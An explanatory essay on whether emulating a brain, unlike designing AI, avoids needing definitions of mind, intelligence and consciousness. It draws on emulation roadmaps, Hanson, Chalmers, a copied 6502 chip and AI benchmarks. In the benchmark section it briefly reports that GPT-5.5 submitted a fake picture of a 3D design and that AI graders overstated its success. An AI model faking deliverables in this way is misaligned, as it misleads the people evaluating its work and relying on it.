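# Brain emulation versus designing intelligence: does copying the brain avoid having to define mind, consciousness and intelligence?

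## What is the difference between emulating a brain and designing an intelligence?

Whole brain emulation, popularly called "mind uploading", is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular brain in software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its parts from the scan, and run the model. If the model reproduced the brain's internal causal workings closely enough, it would behave as that brain would have in the same circumstances. The technology remains almost entirely theoretical for human brains.

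People make existing AI, which can be called "designed AI", by writing or training programs rather than by copying a brain. Some researchers think copying has a conceptual advantage over design, because a designer apparently has to know what a mind is, whereas someone copying a brain might only have to reproduce its parts correctly. Critics reply that people copying a brain also need to know what a mind is when they choose which properties to copy, find out why a copy doesn't work, or decide what counts as a working copy.

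### Scanning, interpreting, running

The brain's basic working units are neurons, cells that transmit information to muscles, glands and other neurons. Synapses are the contact points where one neuron communicates with another (BrainFacts, *The Neuron*, 2012). A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, according to Collin and Whitfield-Gabrieli's *Mapping the multimodal connectome* (2023). A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. Sporns, Tononi and Kötter proposed the word in *The Human Connectome* (2005).

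Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford, describes emulation in three steps. In the first, scanning, technicians fix the tissue chemically to preserve its structure, cut it into manageable pieces and image them. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, and the workshop's consensus was that imaging would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

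The scan produces a large stack of images, which software must then interpret. The software corrects distortions and noise, traces each neuron from slice to slice, identifies synapses and cell types, and estimates the model's parameters. The result is an inventory of the brain's parts, their properties and their connections. A computer then runs a model built from this inventory, calculating each component's next state from its current state and the signals it receives. The model also needs a simulated body, and perhaps simulated surroundings, to supply its inputs and receive its outputs.

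*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides the work differently, into recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and emulation with embodiment, which means connecting the model to a body and an environment. Recording is a separate step because researchers can't tell from the wiring alone how often a neuron fires or what properties its synapses have, so they have to measure activity in a living animal before the destructive scan. At the time of the report, researchers had complete synapse-level connectomes only for small animals, including the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. In the largest human sample, about a cubic millimetre of cortex, they had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 identified neurons.

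A designer starts from a task. In older AI, a programmer wrote out the steps for performing it. Most current systems come from deep learning, in which, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a network learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. The network consists of layers of simple processing units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. When the output is wrong, a training algorithm changes the weights to reduce the error. Developers first do this over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound (pre-training), then refine the result, for instance by rewarding the outputs that people prefer (post-training). Engineers call the units "neurons", but they only loosely resemble biological ones, and their weights come from training rather than from a brain scan.

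Emulating a brain and designing an intelligence both involve fitting parameters, but for different purposes. Zanichelli and colleagues describe tuning an emulation's parameters until the model reproduces the firing rates and spike times that researchers have recorded. A designer adjusts a network until it does the task well, and any internal arrangement that achieves this is acceptable. In an emulation, the parts of the model stand for parts of one brain, and a model that performed better than the brain would be a worse emulation of it.

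### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means using one program to imitate a machine or another program by reproducing its low-level functions. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce them, at some suitable level of description. For example, a program that emulates a computer reproduces what the processor and memory do with stored bits, but not the electronics underneath.

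They also put the distinction in symbols. Let a system S have a state x(t) at time t. It receives an input I and changes by a rule f, while a second rule g turns its state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))  and  O(t) = g(x(t))

Another system, T, has state X, rule of change F and output rule G. T simulates S if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. T emulates S if it also has the same rule of change, F = f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then agree because T runs the same process as S, not because G was chosen to make them agree.

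For example, a machine might accept one number at a time and display the total so far. Its state x is the total, so f(I, x) = x + I, and g displays x. One program imitates it by storing every number entered and adding them all up for each display. Another stores double the total, adding 2I at each step, and displays half the stored figure.

| Number entered | State of the machine | State of the list program | State of the doubling program | Display on all three |
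|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | (2) | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | (2, 3) | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | (2, 3, 4) | 18 | 9 |

Both programs simulate the machine, since their displays always agree with it, but only the doubling program emulates it. Each state of the doubling program corresponds to exactly one state of the machine, and under that correspondence both follow the same rule of change. The list program has no such correspondence, because the lists (2, 3) and (1, 4) are different states of the program but a single state, 5, of the machine. This difference can go unnoticed for a long time until the list runs out of room. If it has room for a thousand entries, the program fails at the next one, while the machine and the doubling program keep working.

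The formula in Sandberg and Bostrom's footnote is stricter than their wording, because it also requires the states of the two systems to stay numerically close. Both programs here satisfy the wording but not the formula.

The strict definition is hard to satisfy for brains. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until two copies diverge, so a model probably couldn't match a brain's outputs indefinitely. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model does something the original might have done. x itself could also be defined in different ways, to include every molecule or only the activity of the neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom write that an emulation has all the "relevant properties" of the original, but which properties are relevant is a large question.

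Zanichelli and colleagues keep the 2008 distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can learn the diarist's style and opinions, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain. If a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely generate a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

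A simulation built from brain data isn't necessarily an emulation. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team intends to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging, which it hopes to collect from roughly 100 people over five years. One of its methods, functional MRI, measures blood oxygenation and flow and can't resolve single neurons. Such a model might predict brain activity very well and still have no parts that correspond to any one person's neurons, in which case it would be a designed AI that models the brain rather than an emulation.

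The term "emulator" is sometimes used differently. In *A theory of neural emulators*, Mitelut (2024) uses it to mean a model trained purely to predict neural activity and behaviour, and conjectures that with enough data such models could match an animal's behaviour, and even its conscious states, without any mechanistic explanation. Mitelut reasons that a sufficiently good predictor implicitly captures the brain's causal pathways. That may be true, but accurate prediction alone doesn't show it, just as correct totals don't show that the list program works like the adding machine.

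### Brains, minds and persons

Sandberg and Bostrom define a brain emulator as software (possibly with dedicated hardware) that models the states and functional dynamics of a brain in fairly fine detail. A mind emulation is a brain emulator detailed and correct enough to produce "the phenomenological effects of a mind". A person emulation is a mind emulation of one particular mind. They also use "person emulation" for a copy that can fill a social role, such as doing a human job, whether or not it has experiences.

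The definition of mind emulation refers to phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, or what it is like to taste coffee or have a headache. The phrase "what it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness*, captures perhaps the most common current notion of a conscious state. It isn't a definition in the usual sense. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, Ned Block says he has no non-circular definition of phenomenal consciousness and offers rough synonyms and examples instead.

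Whether a running model could have mental states depends partly on what mental states are. Functionalists hold that what makes something a particular mental state is its causal role, not what it is made of. In a deliberately simple example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause anxiety, wincing, the belief that something is wrong with the body and a desire to be out of that state. An early version of the theory describes a mind by a table of rules such as "in this state, with this input, go into that state and produce that output". Such a table is very nearly f and g in another notation. A functionalist of this kind who was satisfied that an emulation had the right f at the right level of description would have little reason to deny that it had a mind.

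Functionalism fits well with multiple realizability, the claim that the same mental state can occur in physically different systems. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which humans form with the hippocampus and bees with structures called mushroom bodies. Silicon chips might one day do the same work. Sandberg and Bostrom list multiple realizability as an assumption of mind emulation, but some philosophers doubt that it is as widespread as others have supposed. When experimenters redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the auditory cortex, the animals could see, though poorly, and the auditory cortex developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. The experiment may therefore not be a case of vision in a different kind of tissue.

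### What copying might make unnecessary

People who say that copying a brain avoids the need to define the mind may be thinking of an explanation of how the whole brain works, a definition of intelligence, or a theory of consciousness. These are easy to confuse, and Sandberg and Bostrom mention all three together when they write that researchers might know every component and interaction in the brain without "gaining an insight into how these produce (say) consciousness or intelligence".

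"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" assumes that emulating a brain requires knowledge of its parts and their interactions, but not a total understanding of the brain. It calls this assumption non-organicism. The assumption rests on a distinction between functional understanding, such as knowing why a piece of cortex is organised as it is, and detailed knowledge of what that organisation is and how the tissue responds to signals. According to the paper, a project would still need some functional understanding, but rather little.

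A definition of intelligence would settle what counts as intelligent, and perhaps how to measure it. An examiner could define intelligence as a score on a set of tests while knowing nothing about neurons. A neuroscientist could also trace every step between a question and a spoken answer and have no view on whether the answer showed intelligence.

A theory of consciousness would explain which physical systems have experiences, and why. We might fully explain how the brain produces behaviour and still lack such a theory. Block asks why there couldn't be brains functionally or physiologically just like ours whose owners had different experiences, or none. Block's claim is that nobody can say what rules such brains out, not that they are possible. Consciousness was outside the scope of both the 2008 roadmap and the 2025 report. That is a sensible way to organise technical work, but it isn't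 evidence that a theory of consciousness is unnecessary.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish whether an upload would be the same person as the original from whether it would have a mind. If a team ran two copies from a single scan, philosophers might disagree about which copy, if either, was the original person. The answer wouldn't change how intelligent either copy was or whether it was conscious, so it doesn't affect what we can leave undefined when we copy a brain.

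## How is copying supposed to make a definition of mind unnecessary?

People can often reproduce something without being able to say what it is. A scribe who knows no Greek can copy a Greek manuscript letter by letter, and if the letters are right, the copy will contain the same arguments and jokes as the original. Supporters of whole brain emulation think engineers could copy a brain in a similar way. But the scribe still has to be able to tell letters from stains, and much of the dispute is about how much knowledge of this kind copying a brain would require.

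### The argument in steps

Different writers defend different parts of the argument. In its strongest form, it combines six premises:

1. A brain consists of physical parts. Apart from random noise, what each part does next depends only on its present state and on the signals and other influences that reach it.
2. At some level of detail coarser than single atoms, a model can leave out everything finer and still get the larger system's behaviour right.
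3. Researchers can learn how each kind of part behaves at that level without knowing what the whole brain uses it for.
4. Engineers can record every part of a particular brain, with its state and connections, and can run a model of them all on a computer that someone could actually build.
5. A model with the same parts, connections, starting state and rules will go through the same changes as the brain, or through changes that the brain might have gone through with slightly different noise. Given a suitable body, it will behave as the brain would.
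6. None of this work requires a definition of intelligence or a theory of consciousness.

It follows that engineers could reproduce whatever intelligent behaviour a brain was capable of without defining intelligence or explaining how the brain produces it.

This conclusion covers only behaviour. To extend it to consciousness, a supporter has to add the premise that experience depends only on the properties the model reproduces. A functionalist would accept that premise, but the other six don't establish it. If it is true, engineers wouldn't have to know that to make a conscious copy, only to be sure that they had made one.

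The third premise draws on the assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call non-organicism. In their view, engineers would need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the "local update rules" that change its state from moment to moment. Their example is coherent oscillations, in which many neurons fire in a shared rhythm. These may help with "conceptual binding", roughly the joining of separate features into one idea. If the rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of the neurons will produce them too, even if its builders don't know about binding.

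How much the builders need to understand depends on the level of detail they choose. A model of individual molecules would rely mostly on basic physics, which is well understood, but it would need enormous amounts of data and computing power. A model made of whole brain regions would run on a much smaller computer, but someone would first have to find out what each region computes, which is probably very complicated. Engineers can therefore make up for some of their ignorance with computing power. Most of the experts at the 2007 workshop favoured levels in between, from networks of spiking neurons down to concentrations of chemicals inside cells.

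Sandberg and Bostrom still ask for a little functional understanding, because researchers need theories to recognise which data are relevant, and need to know something about higher-level phenomena to test a model and decide what to measure next. This understanding concerns how the brain works, not what intelligence is. For example, one of the early successes Sandberg and Bostrom list is a model that produces slow-wave sleep. A team would have to know what slow-wave sleep looks like in a brain to recognise it in a model, but it wouldn't need any view about what makes a person intelligent.

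The team can also compare the model with the original brain. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation appeared to have a well-defined goal, whereas nobody had a clear way to measure how far AI was from success.

### Understanding cells instead of brains

The economist Robin Hanson compares brain emulation to moving old software to a new computer. Programmers can study what the old program does and write a new one that works the same way, or they can run the old program on an emulator of the old computer without knowing how the program works. In the interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the science writer John Horgan asked Hanson why engineers should be able to emulate brains that scientists can't explain. Hanson answered that engineers need to understand only how each type of cell processes signals, not why this works at higher levels of organisation.

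Hanson develops the point in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, an undated post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that designing a human-level AI means finding algorithms that can substitute for nearly everything useful that a brain does. Emulating a brain means finding substitutes only for what brain cells do for the brain, which is to take in signals, change their internal states and send signals out. A model can leave out most of a cell's other machinery, such as whatever the cell uses to reproduce. Emulation also requires scans and computers, but the simpler the cells are, the less detailed the scans and the smaller the computers need to be. Hanson therefore thinks the relative difficulty of the two routes depends mainly on whether cells are easier to model than whole brains.

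Hanson points out that a substitute for a brain could be simpler than a substitute for a cell, even though a brain contains its cells and so can't be simpler than they are. There might be a simple way of being intelligent that evolution missed, while brain cells might be too intricate for any simplified model of them to work. Hanson attributes to Yudkowsky the view that intelligence is essentially simple in this way.

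Hanson thinks brain cells are more likely than intelligence to be simple enough to model. He takes "intelligence" to mean roughly "mental betterness", and he sees no reason why being better at a very wide range of mental tasks should have a simple basis, even if each task does on its own. Researchers have managed to emulate brain cells in the first stages of sight and hearing, and he notes that what those cells do for the brain looks quite simple, as does what most cells do in most other organs.

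Trained AI systems now do a very wide range of tasks, and nobody has emulated a human brain. If the easier route is the one that succeeds first, this suggests so far that Hanson is wrong to think copying a brain is easier. Training also casts doubt on his assumption that both routes require people to understand what they are replacing, since developers don't write the algorithms a trained network uses. But Hanson could be wrong about which route is easier and still be right that someone copying a brain needs to understand its cells rather than the whole.

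That claim depends on being able to tell which of the many things happening in a cell are signals. Hanson addresses this in *The Age of Em*. Steven Byrnes quotes the passage in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), then argues that the approach is unlikely to work. Hanson reasons that because the brain's main function is to process signals, evolution should have made that process robust, so the physical variables that carry signals should be fairly isolated from everything else in the cell. Most of the signals also seem to be spikes, brief electrical pulses that are easy to pick out. Hanson adds that this kind of isolation has already let engineers make useful artificial ears and eyes.

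Timothy B. Lee objects in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* that artificial ears are a poor example. Engineers already knew how to turn sound into electrical signals, and they built a device that does the ear's job in a different way rather than scanning an ear and running the scan on a computer. Lee adds that if engineers have to find the brain's key signals and work out how each part transforms them, they do need to understand how the brain works.

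Lee is right about the ears, which are closer to design than to copying. His other objection is weaker, because a researcher could know how every type of neuron turns inputs into outputs without knowing how billions of them together produce a sentence. Sandberg and Bostrom call the first kind of knowledge detailed knowledge, and they agree that an emulation needs it.

In 2016, a reviewer of *The Age of Em* at Econlib complained that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". That complaint would be fair against a claim that emulations would have minds, but it is weaker against the comparison of cells with brains, which is about what engineers must understand to build a working substitute.

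### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses brain emulation to argue that human-level AI is on its way. By "AI" he means any artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, so a successful emulation would count. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The human brain is a machine.
- Before long, we will be able to emulate this machine.
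- If we emulate it, there will be AI.
- So, absent "defeaters", there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. Defeaters are things that stop people from using an ability they have, such as a disaster or a decision not to go ahead. The blog Rationally Speaking (2009) criticised an earlier talk by Chalmers, arguing that with defeaters allowed, the argument amounted to little more than saying that something is true unless it isn't. The published paper defines defeaters more narrowly. If brains turned out to be impossible to emulate, the second premise would be false, and Chalmers couldn't excuse that as a defeater.

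Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to be one, and he sees no reason to treat the brain as an exception. He thinks the most important remaining objection is that something nonphysical affects what the brain does in a way that nobody could emulate. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism, the view that consciousness isn't physical, but finds little evidence for this strong form of it.

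Other critics, including Roger Penrose, have argued that no computer could match human thought. Chalmers replies that an AI needn't be a conventional computer. If Penrose is right that thinking depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. This reply defends Chalmers's conclusion about AI, but it wouldn't defend whole brain emulation, which is software.

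Chalmers gives two reasons to think we will be able to emulate the brain. One is that a computer can simulate microscopic physics as closely as anyone likes, and so could emulate any machine by simulating the physics of its parts. The other is that scientists are steadily getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems. The first reason shows at most that emulation is possible in principle. Sandberg and Bostrom start from a similar claim, that a computer can compute anything a physical system can, but acknowledge that this doesn't make the computation feasible. Chalmers's estimate of when emulation will arrive therefore rests mainly on expected scientific progress.

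The claim that an emulation would be an AI is partly true by definition. Chalmers calls something an emulation only if it simulates the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, so any emulation would behave roughly like a human. All that remains is to show that behaving like a human is enough for intelligence. Block and another philosopher, John Searle, deny this, because a system might duplicate our behaviour and still lack understanding or consciousness.

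Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on that. He stipulates that only behaviour and dispositions to behave count towards intelligence here, and he defines behaviour as a system's physical outputs. He points out that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

This lets Chalmers set consciousness aside, but he still relies on a partial definition of intelligence. Rationally Speaking calls intelligence a notoriously difficult concept to unpack, and copying may remove the need to unpack it much further. If one examiner measures intelligence by vocabulary and another by the ability to run a shop, an emulation that behaves as the original brain would will get about the same marks as the original from both. Its makers needn't decide which examiner is right. Someone who designs an AI to pass the vocabulary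 test has no such assurance that it can run a shop.

This is probably the best reason to think that copying avoids the need to define intelligence, but it applies only to tests of behaviour. An examiner who also required consciousness might fail the copy even though the original passed.

### A chip copied from photographs

A team of three has copied a computer chip in much the way that supporters of emulation propose copying a human brain, which nobody has yet done. The chip was the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II and, in a close variant, the Atari 2600 games console. James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) note in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* that many people knew the chip's instruction set, the list of commands it can execute, but not the physical components that carried them out.

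The team removed the chip's casing with acid and photographed the surface through a microscope. They stripped the chip down to its lowest layer and photographed it again. From the photographs they drew the shapes in each layer as polygons. They used simple rules about how the shapes overlap to produce a complete list of the transistors, the tiny switches that make up the chip, and the connections between them. A program could use this list to work out how the state of the whole chip changed from step to step. The team made only eight errors in more than 20,000 components and corrected them all while still drawing.

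Russ Cox (2011) reports in *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* that the team then copied the Atari's television chip by the same method, joined the two models and ran real Atari games on them without having to debug anything. Another programmer, Michael Steil, later used the recovered circuit to explain some of the 6502's undocumented features.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) then used the copied chip to test the methods of neuroscience. Engineers know that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and carries it out with circuits such as adders and registers, which are small stores for numbers. Jonas and Kording asked whether standard ways of analysing brain data would lead to anything like this description.

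Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the games as three kinds of behaviour. Nobody played them, because the model had no working controls and ran at only about a thousandth of the real chip's speed. Instead, they studied each game as it started up and drew its pictures.

In one experiment they imitated brain damage by forcing each of the 3,510 transistors in turn to stay switched on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. This stopped all three games for 1,560 of the transistors, and only one game for 186. The transistors perform simple functions, such as helping to add numbers, and none of them is specialised for a game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip has "*Donkey Kong* transistors". The other analyses had similar problems.

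| Analysis | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections, in one region of the chip | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to brightness | None of the five examples shown was directly related to the pixel's brightness |
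| Looking for coordination among 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs, but strong coordination overall | Brains show a similar pattern, although the chip's interactions are very simple |
| Averaging the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether activity in one region helped to predict activity in another | Some real influences between circuits | In *Pitfall*, the test missed an obvious influence |
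| Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns | Some patterns followed the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | This revealed little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording conclude that unlimited data wouldn't be enough for neuroscientists to understand a brain with their current methods. They don't claim that the chip is impossible in principle to understand this way. They suggest that researchers would have done better if they had controlled exactly which code it ran, or had known to look for adders.

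Jonas and Kording's results also support the case for copying. They had a complete wiring diagram, could read the state of every transistor and could break any part. They still couldn't work out how the chip was organised, yet the copy ran the games correctly. A copy can therefore work before anyone can explain how it works.

The example is less encouraging about brains, because the people who copied the chip knew things that nobody yet knows about a brain. A transistor has three terminals and always responds in the same way, so once the team had found one, they knew how it would behave. Neurons are partly random, and Jonas and Kording note that the human brain has hundreds of types of them, with a similar variety of proteins at every synapse. The photographs of the chip also missed one of the layers used in manufacturing, so the team had to use their knowledge of chips to infer 1,018 more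 transistors from the rest of the circuit.

The team also knew that it could treat each wire as either on or off. The voltages in a real chip vary continuously, but engineers design chips so that small variations don't affect the logic. Sandberg and Bostrom use computers as an example of scale separation for this reason. Lee's best objection to Hanson is that computers are easy to emulate because their designers wanted systems that are easy to reason about, whereas nobody designed the brain that way. Hanson's point that evolution favours robust signals is a reasonable answer, but a modeller can't use it to work out which details of a neuron are safe to leave out.

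Finally, the team knew what the chip was supposed to do. They could tell that the signal to the television mattered and the warmth of the casing didn't, and a recognisable game on the screen was good evidence that the copy worked. Some of a brain's outputs, such as speech and movement, are just as easy to recognise. But a model brain might speak fluently and still have lost most of the original's childhood memories, and its makers would find out only if they knew to ask about them.

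## Does designing an intelligence require a definition of intelligence?

Copying a brain has a conceptual advantage over designing an intelligence only if designers have to define intelligence. Most had to in the early decades of AI, but most haven't since training replaced hand-written rules. They still need some way to tell good performance from bad.

### Writing down what reasoning is

*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) describes two research programmes that began in the 1950s. One used computers to manipulate symbols that stood for things in the world, and the other used computers to simulate networks of neurons that could learn.

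In Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's theory of intelligence, every generally intelligent system works by manipulating symbols, and any large enough symbol system could be organised to be generally intelligent. Programmers then had to fill in the details. One rule Newell and Simon used was to take whichever available step would bring the description of the current situation closer to the description of the goal. By 1956 they had a program that could solve simple puzzles and prove theorems in logic.

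Everyday life turned out to be much harder to program than logic, because a program could use only the knowledge that someone had put into symbols. In 1973 Marvin Minsky proposed storing this knowledge in "frames", templates for familiar situations such as a child's birthday party. Each frame had slots for details and default values for any that were missing. But someone still had to decide what belonged in the template for a party and what to conclude if there was no cake.

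Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that frames and similar schemes failed, and that the problem of common sense had held up theoretical AI for a decade. They suspected there was no theory of everyday life to write down. A child who plays with liquids and solids for years may learn what usually happens in many cases without learning any rules. The failure of the symbolic programme doesn't prove this, since the rules might exist but be too complicated for programmers to find. Either way, the designers needed to state what common sense consists of and couldn't.

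### Growing an ability instead of specifying it

Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, thought it was a mistake to begin by specifying intelligent behaviour. Symbolic researchers asked what logical structure a system needs to have some property X, whereas Rosenblatt asked what kind of system could "evolve property X". He argued that researchers could sometimes answer this without knowing what structure X requires. Supporters of brain emulation now make a very similar argument for copying the brain. Dreyfus and Dreyfus class Rosenblatt's networks under "modeling the brain", but the networks were designed AI, since they resembled neurons only loosely and got their abilities from training rather than from copying anyone's brain.

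Rosenblatt's machine, the perceptron, learned to sort simple patterns. Work on such networks nearly died out after Minsky and Seymour Papert attacked them in a 1969 book, although the book's mathematics covered only networks with a single layer. Interest returned in the 1980s with networks of several layers. Geoffrey Hinton trained one of these on family relationships without giving it the concepts people usually use to think about them, such as generation and nationality. After training, a few of its units corresponded roughly to these concepts, but most had no meaning that anyone could identify.

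Developers of current AI systems work in much the same way, on a far larger scale. They choose the data, the architecture (the arrangement of units and connections), and an objective, which is a score for the training algorithm to improve. For a language model, the first objective is usually to predict the next piece of text. Nobody writes a rule for translating a poem or noticing sarcasm. The model learns to do these things because they help it predict text, and its developers often discover what it can do only by testing it afterwards.

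Designers still rely on their own ideas of good performance. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that a useful network has to generalise, that is, treat new examples like old ones of the same type, and that somebody has to judge what counts as the same type. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives an example of this difficulty. Most people say 10 comes next after 2, 4, 6, 8. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and then gives 58 when k is 5. Both answers fit the data, so an examiner who marks 58 wrong is applying a standard that the data don't contain.

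Dreyfus and Dreyfus expected designers to build such standards into the structure of each network, which would have no common sense outside the situations its designer had in mind. They thought a network might need human desires, emotions and a humanlike body before it could generalise as people do. Large-scale training has made this worry largely obsolete. Models learn a great deal of human judgement from human writing, and developers then reward the answers that people prefer. People can say which of two answers is better without defining intelligence, so the designers' notion of intelligence enters the model through a very large number of these judgements.

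### A definition in one formula

Legg and Hutter did try to supply a definition. They collected definitions from experts, looked for what these had in common, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. It can be any rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far.
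- μ is an environment, such as a game. It gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given what has happened so far. The rewards tell the agent how well it is doing, so they stand in for a goal.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
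- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

For example, suppose there were only two environments, a simple game with a 3-bit description and chess with a 10-bit one. (A real description of chess would be far longer.) The simple game would get a weight of 1/8 and chess 1/1,024.

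| Agent | Reward in the simple game | Reward in chess | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess specialist | 0 | 1 | about 0.001 |
| Modest general learner | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The modest learner scores 64 times as high as the specialist. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic program that learns from rewards. They disregard how an agent works inside, so even an enormous table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough.

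The formula is precise, but nobody can use it to measure anything exactly, because no program can calculate K for every environment. The scores also depend on the programming language used to measure the descriptions, and changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents.

The weighting is also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter base it on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection is serious because the razor is why very simple environments contribute most of the score. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether a human would do much better than some machine learning algorithms. If the definition leaves that open, it isn't much help to someone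 trying to build a machine with human abilities.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) thought that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build generally intelligent machines would have no reliable way to measure progress. Researchers have made a great deal of progress since then, and have measured much of it with tests that don't assume any theory of intelligence.

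### Tests that need no definition

In *Remote Labor Index*, for example, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project includes a brief, any files needed, and the finished work of a human professional. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project. An AI agent receives the brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

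Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring each project against a detailed checklist. They found that work, particularly in design, could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards, so they asked evaluators for an overall judgement instead. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. The test doesn't need a definition of intelligence, or even a complete definition of good design.

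In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the record had reached 16.1%, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The rise came partly from better models and partly from other changes, such as the use of a second agent in the July tests to inspect the work as a demanding client would and send it back for correction.

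FrontierCode 2.0, a similar test for programming, checks whether a change to a program is good enough for a real open-source project to adopt. A later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1% on it in November 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

People who make such tests still rely on some idea of which abilities matter. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that involve dealing with other people, so an agent could score 100% and still be bad at calming an angry customer. The tests also depend on good human judges. 新智元 reports that when the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, tried AI graders, the graders overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake picture of a 3D design, and a grader could detect the fake only by opening the design itself.

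High scores can mislead in other ways. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. They tried AI on the regular work of their own research organisation, Epoch AI, and the two best models averaged 65%. In a later round with six models, including Fable 5.2, none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

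A definition of intelligence would matter more for deciding what to call these systems than for building or using them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI (artificial general intelligence), or "jagged AGI". Whether Mollick is right depends partly on what general intelligence is. But Anthropic's engineers could build the model, and its customers can find out whether it does their work, without settling that question.

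Needing no definition of intelligence is therefore no longer a distinctive advantage of emulation. Emulation is also not the only approach that needs no explanation of how the whole system produces its behaviour, since developers can train a network without one. A faithful copy would still do about as well as the original on any test of behaviour, but training on very broad data has reduced this narrower advantage.

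### Starting from a conscious original

Copying has a stronger claim to an advantage for consciousness. We can be confident that the person whose brain is copied is conscious without having a theory of consciousness. A designed system has no conscious original, so judging whether it is conscious requires some other kind of evidence.

Asking a system whether it is conscious isn't enough to find out. A model trained on human writing may call itself conscious because people do, or its developers may have instructed it to say that it isn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* concludes that neither answer is believable.

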